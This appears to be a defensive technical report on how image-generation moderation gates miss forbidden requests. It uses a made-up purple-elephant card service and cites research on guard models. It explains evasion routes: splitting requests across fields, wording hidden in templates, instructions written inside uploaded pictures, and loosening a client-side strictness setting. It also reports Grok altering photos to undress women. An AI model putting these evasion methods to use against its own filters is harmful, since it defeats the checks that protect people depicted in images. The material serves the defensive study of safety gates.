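# Moderating Every Part of an Image Request: Hidden Template Text, Split Prompts and the Coverage a Moderation Gate Needs

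## How an image request is put together and where it is moderated

Image generators are models that turn a written description, sometimes with a picture attached, into a new picture. The companies that run them forbid some kinds of image and enforce the ban with a moderation gate, a step that decides whether a request may go on to the image model. What the gate should check is obvious when the request is a single typed sentence, but many products now assemble requests from stored text, menu choices, typed details, uploaded photographs and earlier messages. A gate that checks only some of those pieces can let through a request for a forbidden image, even if it classifies every piece it checks correctly.

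A made-up greeting-card service shows the problem at its smallest. Every card starts from one stored sentence:

> A {style} card showing a {colour} {animal} in {place}, with the words {caption}

This is a template, a stored prompt with fixed text and fields to fill in. A field is any separate piece of a request that a person can set, so the five slots in braces are fields, and an uploaded photograph would be another. The service's only rule is that it makes no pictures of purple elephants. This rule stands in for whatever a real service forbids. It allows purple and elephants separately but forbids the combination.

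Real products work much like this. OpenAI added templates to ChatGPT's image tool in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gives "Poster" and "Merch" as examples, which users fill in with their own information, design elements and styles. Each template starts from a basic prompt, and the user then answers questions, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*. For product photos, the user supplies a picture of the product, then a style such as Clean Studio or Dramatic. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, a fault that affects one request in a million would occur 4,000 times a week.

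### From the form to the picture

Suppose a customer picks "watercolour", "red" and "fox" from menus, then types "a snowy wood" for the place and "Happy birthday Nora" for the caption. Before any model runs, the service's software uses plain text substitution to put the five values into the template, producing "A watercolour card showing a red fox in a snowy wood, with the words Happy birthday Nora". The customer supplied nine of the seventeen words, and the author of the template supplied the other eight.

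The person who writes a template and the person who fills it in may be different people. On the card service, the writer is presumably an employee. In ChatGPT, the writer can be a stranger. OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* explains that a user can share the prompt behind an image as a "Prompt template" link, and whoever opens the link can make their own version. That person adds photos and details to the wording the writer chose.

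The joined sentence often goes next to a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or rewords a request before the image is made. For the fox card, it might add soft light, falling snow, a paper texture and a style of lettering. Rewriters exist because image models tend to do better with detailed prompts, and some run unless a developer turns them off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists four versions of the Imagen model for which rewriting is on by default. In the image generation tool of OpenAI's programming interface, the main language model automatically revises the prompt and returns the new wording in a field called revised_prompt.

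The rewriter matters to moderation because it can add content that nobody typed. For example, the card service might offer "surprise me" as a colour, and a customer might choose it along with "elephant". The joined sentence doesn't mention purple, but if the rewriter adds "purple", the image model receives a forbidden request that neither the customer nor the template's author made.

Whether the card service can see the rewritten prompt depends on the supplier. Google returns it only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. The fox sentence has 17, but its fixed words and first four fields account for 14 of them, so a 16-word caption would bring the total to 30, and the service would receive the picture without the text that produced it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, by contrast, explains that if an Azure deployment does not return the revised_prompt field, rewriting is not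 available for that model. A developer who moved from one supplier to the other and took a missing rewritten prompt as proof that no rewriting had happened would sometimes be wrong.

The image model receives the assembled prompt, which is the complete input, including any pictures, after the software has joined and rewritten all the parts. Many image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the encoded text. Others are part of a chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes such an image generator in GPT-4o, which can also take images as inputs and transform them. This difference matters less than it may seem to someone building a gate, because in both designs any part of the input may change the picture.

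The finished card then goes back to the customer, who may ask for changes. If the next message is "make the fox bigger", the first card becomes an input to the second. By default, OpenAI's tool lets the model choose whether to make a new image or edit one already in the conversation, so the inputs can depend on the model's choice.

### Where a check can act, and what kind of check

A service can stop a request at three points along this path. The first exists only in products where people request pictures through a chat model, which can decline to start the image tool. OpenAI described refusals of this kind in 2025. The card service uses a form instead of a chat model, so it lacks this check. The second point is the input check, which runs on the text and any uploaded pictures before the image model starts. The third is the output check, which runs on the finished image before the user sees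 it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's safety document for that release, describes a product with checks at all three points.

The three checks differ in what they can cover. The chat model can base a refusal only on what has happened so far, so it misses any text that a later step adds. An input check can in principle cover every part of the request, provided that every part is connected to it. An output check needs no list of fields, because the picture reflects whatever the fields contributed. However, it runs last, after the service has used the computing time, and it has to recognise forbidden content from the picture alone.

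A service has to choose what kind of check to use as well as where to put it. The simplest kind is a word list. The card service could block any text that contains both "purple" and "elephant", which takes a few lines of code, costs almost nothing to run and is easy to explain to a customer who complains. But the rule is about what the picture shows, and the list only matches strings of letters, so it would also block a grey elephant in a field of purple lavender and would pass a violet elephant.

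A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as allowed or forbidden under a policy. Its developers train it on labelled examples, and it typically gives a score, say 0.83 for "purple elephant", which the service compares with a threshold it chooses. With decent training data, a classifier can learn that a violet elephant counts but lavender in the background doesn't. However, someone has to supply those examples, and new ones when the policy changes.

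The third kind is a language model applying a written policy. The service writes its rule out in sentences and asks the model whether a given request breaks it. This suits rules with unclear cases, such as whether the purple elephant rule covers a stuffed toy elephant, a grey elephant under purple stage lights, or a fox card whose caption reads "purple elephant". A written policy can answer each of these in a line, and the service can edit that line the same afternoon. The check is slower and more expensive, though, and can also be inconsistent on close calls. OpenAI seems to have decided that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. For the check that runs before a request reaches the image system, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, names safety classifiers, and OpenAI's card for version 2.5 names policy checks by a language model.

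### Counting a check's errors

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works. Suppose the card service tests its gate on 200 requests that its staff labelled by hand, of which 20 ask for a purple elephant and 180 don't. The gate blocks 16 of the 20 and, by mistake, 9 of the 180.

Recall is the share of forbidden items that a check catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that it wrongly blocks, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. Improving one usually worsens the other. With a lower classifier threshold, the gate catches more purple elephants but also wrongly blocks more grey ones standing in lavender.

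Even with a false positive rate of 5%, most of the requests a gate blocks can be innocent if forbidden requests are rare, as they hopefully are among real customers. Suppose one request in a thousand asks for a purple elephant. Out of 100,000 requests, the gate stops 80 of the 100 forbidden ones and 4,995 innocent ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are innocent. The service's operators will feel strong pressure to check less, and they may be tempted to skip the fields that look harmless.

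Recall also depends on what the tester counts. The card service counted requests. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 counts generated images that violated policy, and defines combined recall as the share of those that either the prompt check or the image check caught. Both methods are reasonable, but 80% recall under one is not comparable to 80% under the other. And if the card service's staff pasted their 200 requests straight into the filter as complete sentences, they tested only the filter, not whether the live website sends it complete sentences.

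### Misjudging a request and never reading it

Suppose a service sends a customer a card showing a purple elephant, which its moderation gate should have blocked. The gate may have received the full sentence, including "a violet elephant", and the classifier may have wrongly scored it just below the threshold.

The other possibility is that the gate received only the caption. This is an easy mistake, because developers might assume that the menus offer only approved words, that the place is harmless, and that people write rude things in the caption. They therefore connect only the caption to the filter. The filter correctly passes "Happy birthday Nora", but it doesn't check "purple" from the colour menu or "elephant" from the animal menu, and the image model draws what the assembled prompt describes.

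Both failures give the customer the same picture, but their repairs have almost nothing in common. For the violet elephant, the service needs better training examples, a clearer policy or a lower threshold. None of these would help the caption-only gate, because even a filter with perfect recall on captions would let every purple elephant through. That service has to change what it sends to the filter.

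The two failures also look different in the gate's log. When the filter misjudges a prompt, a reviewer can find the error, because the violet elephant is there, marked "allowed". In the caption-only log, every entry is correct, including "Happy birthday Nora: allowed", so even a careful review cannot reveal a problem in text the gate never checked. Once a bad picture has surfaced, a reviewer can quickly tell the two failures apart by running the full assembled prompt through the same filter. If the filter now blocks it, the gate was checking too little of the prompt. If the filter still passes it, the filter misjudged it, and the gate may also have been checking too little.

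The reading failure is called a coverage gap, which is an input, or a combination of inputs, that affects the image but that the gate never checks. Coverage is the share of the inputs able to affect the image that the gate checks, alone and in combination. For example, suppose a card service forbids purple elephants but sends each field to the filter separately. The filter would allow "purple" and allow "elephant", so it would read every word the customer chose without ever checking the two together. The rest of this report covers coverage gaps of this and other kinds. Building a more accurate filter is a large topic of its own.

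### What happens when image tools lack working checks

Real moderation gates exist to stop images that hurt people. In December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would alter photographs of women posted there to undress them. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour, before the company put the function behind a paywall. Users mostly asked for these edits in plain words, so the case is evidence of the damage an image tool can do when its checks are weak or absent, rather than of coverage gaps in particular.

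The study itself examined phone apps that move a face from one photograph to another. The researchers tested 155 of them by hand with AI-generated pictures to see whether each app would refuse to produce a nude image. They did not try to get around any safeguards. They found that 70% of the apps had no safeguard, which this report would call a coverage of zero. The figure was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's.

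Daffalla and colleagues excluded another 50 apps from the test because their users upload only a face, and the developer supplies the picture it goes into. Most of the finished image's content therefore comes from someone other than the user, as it does with a shared prompt. A gate that checked only the user's upload would receive only ordinary portraits.

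## How checking only part of a request fails

A greeting-card service can fail to check a purple elephant chosen in its own form as easily as a face-swap service can fail to check the picture around an uploaded face. Suppose the card service's developers discover that its moderation gate checks only the caption, so they connect the colour and animal menus to the gate as well.

### Three purple elephants

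The gate now joins the colour, animal and caption and sends the text to the filter. A customer picks "red" and "fox", writes "Happy birthday Nora", and types "a meadow where a purple elephant is dancing" in the place box. The filter receives only "red fox Happy birthday Nora" and passes it, so the finished card shows a fox and a purple elephant.

The unchecked part can also be the template's own wording. Suppose an employee writes a Mardi Gras template that begins "A {style} card showing a purple {animal}", and a customer enters "elephant" as the animal. Even a gate that checks everything the customer entered will miss "purple", because that word is fixed text in the template.

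The second failure remains even if the developers connect every field to the filter, as long as the filter receives the fields one at a time. A per-field check judges each field on its own, so it correctly allows "purple" and "elephant" separately.

Adjusting the filter can't fix this. A gate that checks each field separately allows a request when every field passes. To allow purple foxes it has to pass "purple", and to allow grey elephants it has to pass "elephant", so it will also allow a purple elephant. The service could ban the colour or the animal, but then it would also reject harmless requests for purple foxes or grey elephants.

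Giving the filter all five values together isn't enough either. The values "purple" and "elephant" break the rule in the template "a {colour} {animal}" but not in "an {animal} under a {colour} sky". The filter also needs the template's fixed words so that it can check the complete text in the order the image model will receive it, which is called a whole-prompt check.

In the third failure, the gate checks the whole sentence, but the sentence changes afterwards. A prompt rewriter can change it, as when a customer asks for a "surprise me" colour, and so can a default value. Suppose a customer picks "elephant" and leaves the colour blank. The gate checks the sentence with the blank in it, and then the software fills in the colour of the month, which in May is purple. If a reviewer investigates a complaint about the image in June, when the default is green, repeating the order produces a green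 elephant instead of the original purple one.

A later edit to a stored template has the same effect. For example, a reviewer approves a template in March, and the service records the approval under the template's number so that it doesn't have to check the fixed words on every order. In April a colleague adds "purple" before the animal. The template's number stays the same, so the March approval still applies and the new word goes unchecked.

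### The coverage condition

Write f1 to fn for the fields of a request, and T for everything the service does to turn them into an input for the image model, including adding fixed text, filling in defaults and rewriting. The assembled prompt is then

A = T(f1, ..., fn)

A gate with full coverage meets two requirements:

1. It judges the exact A that the service sends to the image model.
2. Every input that affects the image enters some judgement.

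An input affects the image if changing it can change the image while everything else, including the random noise a diffusion model starts from, stays the same.

The first requirement includes the word "exact" because T may give different results from the same fields. A rewriter, for example, may word the same request differently on each run. If the gate runs its own copy of the rewriter and judges the result, it may approve a prompt for a grey elephant while the image model receives one for a purple elephant. The service has to produce A once, judge it, and send that same copy. This is fairly easy to test because the service can record the text the filter judged and the text sent to the image model, then compare them character by character. If a supplier rewrites the prompt after the gate and doesn't return the new wording, no input check can meet the first requirement.

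The second requirement is needed because a filter can receive A, which is supposed to be the complete input, without checking all of it. If A contains an uploaded photograph, a text classifier will check only the words. Some inputs may also be sent separately from the prompt, such as a slider setting for how closely the result should follow the photograph.

The gate that skipped the place box fails both requirements. The per-field gate meets the second, because it judged every field, but it never judged A. The gate that approved a sentence with a blank colour judged a different prompt from the one the service sent. Meeting both requirements doesn't guarantee a correct decision, because a classifier can receive the whole prompt "a violet elephant" and score it too low.

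### Why neither check replaces the other

The purple elephant is a made-up example of harmless parts that form a forbidden whole, but researchers have found the same pattern in models that take a picture and text together. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this pattern because safety evaluations often treat the two inputs separately. According to *VLSU Plugin*, a page about this research from the testing software maker Promptfoo, models often judge single inputs with over 90% accuracy but fall to between 20% and 55% when they have to interpret the two together. The page also reports that in 34% of the errors, the model had classified each part correctly. These models were interpreting pictures, not guarding an image generator, so the figures for a gate could be quite different.

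Ordinary safety data contains few cases in which a harmless picture and harmless text are harmful together. *CSR-Bench* (2026), another test of combined inputs, searched roughly 80,000 picture-and-text samples from one existing dataset for such pairs and found 40, or one in 2,000. A filter trained on data like this would see very few of these combinations, and a good score on such data would be weak evidence that the filter can catch them.

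A test can also appear to cover combinations without doing so. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a classifier that received a blank grey image in place of each photograph in one benchmark. It could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the text alone, scoring between 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

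To address this, the researchers paired both safe and hazardous scenes with each of two kinds of request, so that only one combination in each group of four is unsafe. The card service could do the same with a purple elephant, a purple fox, a grey elephant and a grey fox. A filter that checks only the colour gives the purple elephant and the purple fox the same score, so it can't reliably pick out the forbidden card.

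A whole-prompt check can also fail, because the classifier may cut off a long prompt. Suppose the rewriter expands the card's sentence to 400 words about paper grain and falling snow, and the classifier reads only the first 300 words of the prompt. The customer's caption comes last and asks for a small purple elephant in the corner. The gate sends the classifier the exact prompt, but the classifier discards the caption. A check on the caption alone would have caught the elephant.

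A classifier can also read the full text and still give the forbidden part too little weight. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this. The researchers ran each of 6,795 harmful queries through five guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the test with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached to each query. The passages didn't make the queries any less harmful, so the labels should have stayed the same.

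The guards changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model. Some changes corrected a mistake, but on average 72% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 performed worst, although it was the newest of the three Meta guards tested.

She and colleagues found that a single passage caused most of the decline in the guards' performance and that further passages added little, which suggests that length was not the main cause. With eight or more passages, most queries exceeded the amount of text one guard could accept, so the researchers left it out of those runs. Giving the guards more time to reason and telling them about the added context didn't help much either. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, far more than a greeting card needs, but a rewriter or a long stored template could add that much.

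The per-field check is needed only because current classifiers are limited. A perfect classifier that could read text of any length would make it unnecessary, because A already contains every field. Even that classifier would have to check the whole prompt, because the purple elephant isn't in any single field. A service that can run only one of the two checks should probably choose the whole-prompt check.

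### The same problem in computer security

Complete mediation, a security principle from the 1970s, requires a system to check every access to every object it protects, including during unusual occasions such as start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. For the card service, these might be an automatic retry after a failed order or the preview an employee uses when writing a template. If either reaches the image model without passing through the gate, coverage is incomplete, however well the gate handles customers' orders.

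Complete mediation also calls for skepticism about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the facts behind that result change, the system must update it. The March approval broke this rule. The service could tie the approval to the template's exact wording instead of its number, so that any edit would cancel it.

Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it. Suppose a developer adds a "border" field to the card form and forgets to connect it to the filter. The mistake may go unnoticed for months if the gate ignores fields it doesn't recognise, but customers will complain the same day if the gate refuses any order containing such a field.

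The gap in the third failure has a standard name, time of check to time of use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as checking a resource that can change before it is used, which can make the check invalid. In one of its examples, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file, looking it up by name both times. Anyone who swaps the file between the two steps can make the program write somewhere the user has no permission to write. The card service's template number works like the file name, since it stays the same when the template's contents change.

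MITRE advises locking the resource before the check, so that the program uses what it checked. Shortening the gap between the check and the use makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. For the card service, locking means finalizing the text of A before the filter receives it and allowing no edits afterwards.

AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools and websites, have the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on it. The first, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks and adapted three defences from older systems. Together, the defences cut the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The card service should be able to do much better because it holds its own text and can freeze a copy, while an agent often checks a web page that somebody else can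 change at any moment.

The closest precedent for the second failure comes from network monitoring. Computers send data in packets, which a network may split into fragments for the receiving machine to reassemble. An intrusion detection system searches copies of this traffic for signs of an attack, often particular strings of letters. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that very small fragments don't hold enough data to filter on. The system therefore has to reassemble the fragments before searching them, just as the card service has to join "purple" and "elephant".

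The monitor also has to reassemble the fragments exactly as the receiving machine does, and machines differed in how they did this. When two fragments overlapped and disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while some other systems kept the newer data in certain cases. The same fragments could therefore produce different messages on different machines. A monitor without information about the receiver's system had no way to determine whether its reconstruction matched the receiver's. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial products, and all four were vulnerable to every kind of attack they tried.

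A moderation gate has the same problem if it assembles the prompt with its own copy of the template software. Suppose a fault in the web page sends the colour twice, first "grey" and then "purple". If the gate's copy keeps the first value and the main software keeps the last, the filter approves a prompt for a grey elephant but the customer receives a purple one.

In *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi say that the classic defence against fragmentation attacks became reassembling the fragments and converting the result to one consistent form. This took a lot of resources, because standards at the time required a monitor to keep track of a million connections at once. The card service already builds the complete sentence for the image model, so checking it takes one more call to the filter. A gate that follows whole conversations will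 have to store more.

Cleaning up text after a check can also produce a prompt that was never checked. MITRE's *CWE-182* covers filters that remove part of an input and leave behind something unsafe. In one listed case, a filter deletes a piece of web code nested inside another copy of itself, and the remaining pieces join to form the code it was meant to remove. The card service could do this by accident if its software deletes anything in brackets because the image model handles bracketed notes badly. A customer who types "a purple (bench beside an) elephant" has described two separate things, but after the deletion the prompt reads "a purple elephant".

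MITRE recommends putting input into its final form before validating it, and checking that related fields are consistent. It also recommends accepting only values from a known list. In its example, "boat" is a real word but not a valid entry in a colour field. Such a list would have stopped a customer from typing a whole scene into that field, but it would not block "purple" and "elephant", because both are valid entries.

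### Where the comparison breaks down

In most of these examples, a program with the right data can get a definite answer, such as whether a user has permission to write to a file or whether a network message contains a particular string. The card service, however, can reassemble its prompt perfectly and still have to decide whether "an elephant the colour of a ripe aubergine" breaks the rule. Parsing the sentence won't settle this, because it contains no forbidden word and the answer depends on knowing what colour aubergines are.

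In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the text itself, such as whether it contains a word from a given list, from semantic rules, which concern what the text means or does. They argue that no filter can enforce semantic rules perfectly, and they draw on Rice's theorem (1953). By that theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. Language models can take programs and step-by-step instructions as input, so the same limit applies to a filter that must judge what those instructions would produce.

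The theorem assumes programs and memory of unlimited size. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't strictly apply to real systems, and they rely instead on experience with computer viruses, where judging a program's behaviour is hard in practice. The theorem seems even less relevant to the card service, whose prompts are mostly short descriptions with nothing to compute. The service's problems are more like the aubergine example than like undecidable programs. A decent classifier will judge most such descriptions correctly, but the service won't be able to prove in advance which ones it will get wrong.

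### When every piece is allowed

Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument, which applies to syntactic rules as well. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S({e1, e2, ..., en})

where the e's are pieces that the filter permits and S is the structure that joins them. A user who knows S can request each piece in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. The filter judges every piece correctly and never receives w. Banning the pieces is no solution, because any text can be broken down into letters, and a model that couldn't produce letters would be useless.

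They extend this to the extreme case of a model that may give only two different answers. If the model follows instructions well enough, a user can treat one answer as 0 and the other as 1, and recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. In this worst case, a filter on the model's answers could prevent the leak only by allowing a single answer to everything.

This resembles the per-field failure, with S in place of T, except that in the argument by Glukhov and colleagues the user joins the pieces outside the system, where no filter can check the result. On the card service, the service's own software joins them just before the image model starts, so the argument doesn't justify checking each field alone. It does apply to a customer who orders a grey elephant and recolours it in a photo editor at home. No moderation gate can prevent that, and the service would be unwise to promise otherwise.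 Requests spread over several turns of a conversation fall between these two cases, and whether a gate can catch them depends on how much of the conversation it receives.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe practical limits to the argument. The user has to know both the structure and which pieces to ask for, and sometimes anyone who knows that much already has the forbidden text. For example, a person who can spell out "purple elephant" letter by letter gains nothing from a model that supplies the letters. With pictures, the user usually wants the drawing itself, and separate pieces may be of little use to someone who can't combine them convincingly.

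As a strict defence, they propose limiting a language model to a small set of approved templates with slots for the details, so that the provider can examine every template in advance. The slots hold pointers to material stored elsewhere, so what they refer to doesn't affect the check on the templates. An image service can't apply that guarantee directly, because its model has to draw what is in the slots.

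Checking prompts in advance can come close to full coverage if every slot is a menu. With 6 styles, 12 colours, 40 animals and 30 places, and no caption, the card service could produce 86,400 different prompts. That is few enough to run through a slow, careful filter once, with staff reviewing the doubtful ones. The service would block the 180 prompts that ask for a purple elephant before any customer could order them. This works only while the wording stays fixed and nothing rewrites it afterwards. Adding an eight-word caption drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000 words would multiply the total by about 4 × 10^29, making it impossible to check everything in advance.

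A filter can fail even when it receives the whole prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until a set amount of computing has been done. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the instruction inside, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The proof shows that such models can exist, but doesn't measure how often an ordinary filter misses an ordinary request. Still, it is a reason to be wary of guarding a capable model with a much weaker filter, especially if a powerful rewriter between them can interpret text that the filter can't.

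Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for checks on a model's output, but only where it is hard to judge whether the output is harmful. The result matters little for the card service, because a purple elephant is easy to recognise in a finished picture. It matters more for a service that forbids fake photographs of real events, since such a picture may contain nothing to show that it is fake.

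## Listing every input, including templates written by other users

A service needs a list of its inputs before it can send them all to its moderation gate. The list can start with the order form, which at the card service has five fields: style, colour, animal, place and caption. But the form doesn't show the template's fixed wording, the colour of the month or anything the prompt rewriter adds, and each of these put a purple elephant on a card in the examples above.

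A more reliable method works backward from the call that the service's software makes to the image model, because almost everything that affects the picture has to pass through that call. Developers can record the call for a real order and trace each value in it back until they reach a person who chose the value, a constant in the code, or an outsider such as the owner of a website. If a value comes from a database, they need to keep tracing, because somebody wrote it there.

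Suppose the card service has grown, and now accepts photographs, lets customers write templates for each other and offers changes to finished cards. The call for one order might contain these values:

```
prompt:      A watercolour card on rough paper, showing a red fox
             in a snowy wood at dusk, with the words Happy birthday Nora
exclude:     blur, extra legs
pictures:    nora.jpg
mask:        none
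strength:    0.6
size:        1024 x 1536
seed:        48213
strictness:  2
```

The customer typed "a snowy wood" and the caption, and picked the fox and its colour from menus. "At dusk" came from the rewriter, which follows instructions a developer wrote. "On rough paper" came from a stored description that the software adds whenever somebody picks watercolour, and any of the service's designers can edit it. The file nora.jpg is a cropped copy of the customer's photograph, so the gate should check that copy. The mask is empty in this order, but it goes on the list too because other customers will mark part of a picture to change.

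The last value, strictness, is included because some suppliers let the caller adjust their moderation. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, a help page from a company that sells access to image models, describes a setting that runs from 0, the strictest, to 5, with 2 as the default. It suggests a higher value to developers whose acceptable content keeps getting flagged. If the card service's web page sends this number with the order, a customer who knows how to edit a web request can loosen the supplier's checks, so the service should set the number on its own server.

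A few inputs are added after the service sends its request to the image model. If the supplier runs its own rewriter and doesn't share the new wording, that rewriter belongs on the list as an input the service can't read. The developers also have to list the inputs for every other place in the software that calls the image model, including the retries and employee previews that customers never use.

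Images are especially easy to miss because they can enter a request through several fields. In *Why Prompt-Only Moderation Failed in My AI Generation App*, the developer Bob says his text check worked until his app began accepting source and reference images. He then had to collect image URLs from different fields of the request and combine them with the prompt into a single moderation input. This is one developer's account of his own product, and it gives no figures, but a growing service could easily make the same mistake.

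If the gate downloads a picture from a web address and the image model then downloads it again, the owner of that address can serve them different pictures. The service can avoid this by downloading the picture once and passing the same copy to both.

For each input, the developers should record who can edit it, when it was last checked, and whether the user can see it. The list of editors shows who could introduce a forbidden word, perhaps by accident. The date of the last check is of little use unless the developers compare it with the date of the last change to catch, for example, a template that a reviewer approved in March and a colleague edited in April. Recording visibility matters for fairness, because a customer can hardly be responsible for wording that the service hid.

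### The inputs to look for

Most services will have a main prompt, some fixed template text and some fields, and the only difficulty is describing them accurately. A field that looks like a menu may also accept typed text. According to OpenAI's help page, users can answer ChatGPT's follow-up questions about a template by picking an option or typing an answer, and some templates also accept a reference image. A developer who recorded a question about style as "menu, eight approved values" would miss the typed answers.

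Style presets send the image model text that the user doesn't see. A customer who picks "Mardi Gras" sees only those two words, but the model might receive "purple, green and gold throughout". The inventory has to list the stored wording, and the gate has to check that wording instead of the preset's name.

Many image models accept an exclusion prompt, separate from the main prompt, that lists things the picture should not contain. Exclusions can also affect what does appear. If the main prompt asks for an elephant among purple lanterns and the exclusion prompt contains "grey", the model might well colour the elephant purple. The gate therefore needs both texts, with a label on each, because if the exclusions were simply added to the end of the main prompt before the check, a customer who excluded "purple elephant" would appear to be asking for one.

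Reference pictures may be new or stored. ChatGPT Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, lets people save a photograph under a name, as Dirty Static's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 Adds Faster Animated GIF Editing* (2026) reports. Typing @ and the name in a later chat reuses the picture without another upload. On a card service with the same feature, a customer could save a photograph of a purple toy elephant as "Trunky" and ask, six months later, for "@Trunky in a meadow". That sentence would pass a text filter. The photograph might also have passed a check at upload, if the service had no rule about purple elephants at the time, or allowed photographs of toys but not drawings of elephants. The gate therefore has to check the stored picture again, together with the new sentence.

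Users can point to part of a picture with a mask, a sketch or a comment. ChatGPT's editor lets them highlight an area and describe a change, but OpenAI warns that the edit may extend beyond the highlight, so a gate that checked only the highlighted area would miss some of what could change. The Sketch feature lets users draw something and add written instructions. If a user draws an elephant with a purple pencil and writes "turn this into a watercolour", only the drawing contains the forbidden part of the request.

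Comments can be even harder to moderate. OpenAI says users can place the comments added in version 2.5 directly on an image. A comment such as "make this purple" is unclear without its position, so the gate has to receive the comment, the image and the chosen position together.

Uploaded pictures may also contain writing. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* that image editors can follow instructions that appear inside an uploaded picture. The inventory should therefore count writing in a picture as text from whoever supplied the picture, even if the order form has no text box.

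The remaining inputs come from the system's records or from elsewhere, and the user may have forgotten them or never known about them. If a customer once told the service that she loves purple, its software may add "in the customer's favourite colour, purple" to every order, including one for her nephew's elephant card. The list needs one entry for such preferences and the longer notes that chat products keep as memory, and another for the earlier messages and pictures in a session. It also needs separate entries for the rewriter's output and the instructions that developers give the rewriter, because a small edit to those instructions can change the wording of every order.

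Search results are the input a service controls least. OpenAI introduced a thinking mode with Images 2.0 that can use live web search data when making a picture. Suppose a customer of a service with that ability asks for "a card with the mascot of Nora's school", and a search finds that the mascot is a purple elephant. The request now includes "purple elephant", which no user typed. Whoever runs the school's website can change this input at any time, and the service won't detect a change until it next runs the search.

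Numbers such as size, strength and seed can also affect a picture, but a text classifier can't usefully judge a value like 0.6. It's enough to accept only values within a fixed range and let the software pick the seed, which sets the starting noise. Some seeds may still add something no one asked for, and only a check on the finished picture can catch that.

### Templates with an author and a user

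A stored template becomes more complicated when one customer writes it and another runs it. In Microsoft's Designer app, the author wrote a normal prompt, put brackets around the words other people could change, and shared a link (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's example was a photorealistic image of a cute alien with purple fur, with "photorealistic", "cute" and "purple fur" in brackets. A friend could make a cute green alien instead, but couldn't change the word "alien".

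Suppose Ines writes a carnival template for the card service and Tom runs it. Tom's page shows one box, labelled "animal", and he types "fox". The stored text is

> A {animal} at a carnival, with a small purple elephant in the corner

Tom never sees that text. If the gate misses the elephant, he receives a forbidden picture he didn't ask for. Otherwise, he receives a message that his request broke the rules, although he typed only "fox".

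Ines also has less control than she might think. Suppose she writes another template, "A grey {animal} in a meadow", to get a grey animal, and Tom types "elephant painted purple" in the box. The assembled prompt is "A grey elephant painted purple in a meadow", and the image model will probably draw some purple. Replacing the box with a menu of animals wouldn't guarantee the colour either if the service also lets Tom upload a picture or ask for changes afterwards.

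Tom may also be able to change the template's fixed words. If the web page joins Ines's text with his answers and sends the finished sentence to the server, his own computer produces that sentence, so he can change any word of it. A safer design is for the page to send only the template's identifier and Tom's answers, and for the server to look up the stored text and combine them.

### Publication, edit and use

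A service can check a shared template when the author publishes it, whenever the author edits it, or each time somebody runs it. The first two require far fewer checks. If Ines edits her template twice and 10,000 people run it, checking at publication and at each edit takes three checks, while checking every run adds 10,000 more.

A reviewer checking a template at publication has to judge a sentence with blanks in it. "A {colour} {animal}" is acceptable as written, but the values somebody puts in the two slots could make it unacceptable. The reviewer can try sample values, though not every caption or photograph that a future customer might supply.

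Rechecking a template at each edit catches an author who publishes something innocent and changes it later, but it misses changes made outside the template. Suppose Ines's template uses the Mardi Gras preset, and a designer adds purple to the preset. Every later card will be different, but the service won't recheck the template because Ines hasn't edited it. The same problem arises when the service changes its policy, since a template that was allowed on Monday may be forbidden on Tuesday without any edit.

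The fixed text, Tom's answers, the presets, the uploads and the current policy all exist together only when the template is used. A service can't skip the check at that point, which also catches most of what the earlier checks would have caught. The one exception is an all-menu template whose every combination the service has approved in advance. Even then, the service needs to do a simple look-up at each use to confirm that the request matches an approved combination.

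The earlier checks are still worth having. Ines's fixed wording is the same in all 10,000 runs, so a classifier that misreads it once will probably misread it in most of them, and the errors don't average out as they might across 10,000 unrelated requests. A slower model or a person can review the template carefully when Ines publishes it, which adds little work per run. Ines then gets the refusal and can fix the template, and Tom doesn't get a refusal he can do nothing about.

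### Locked versions and visible text

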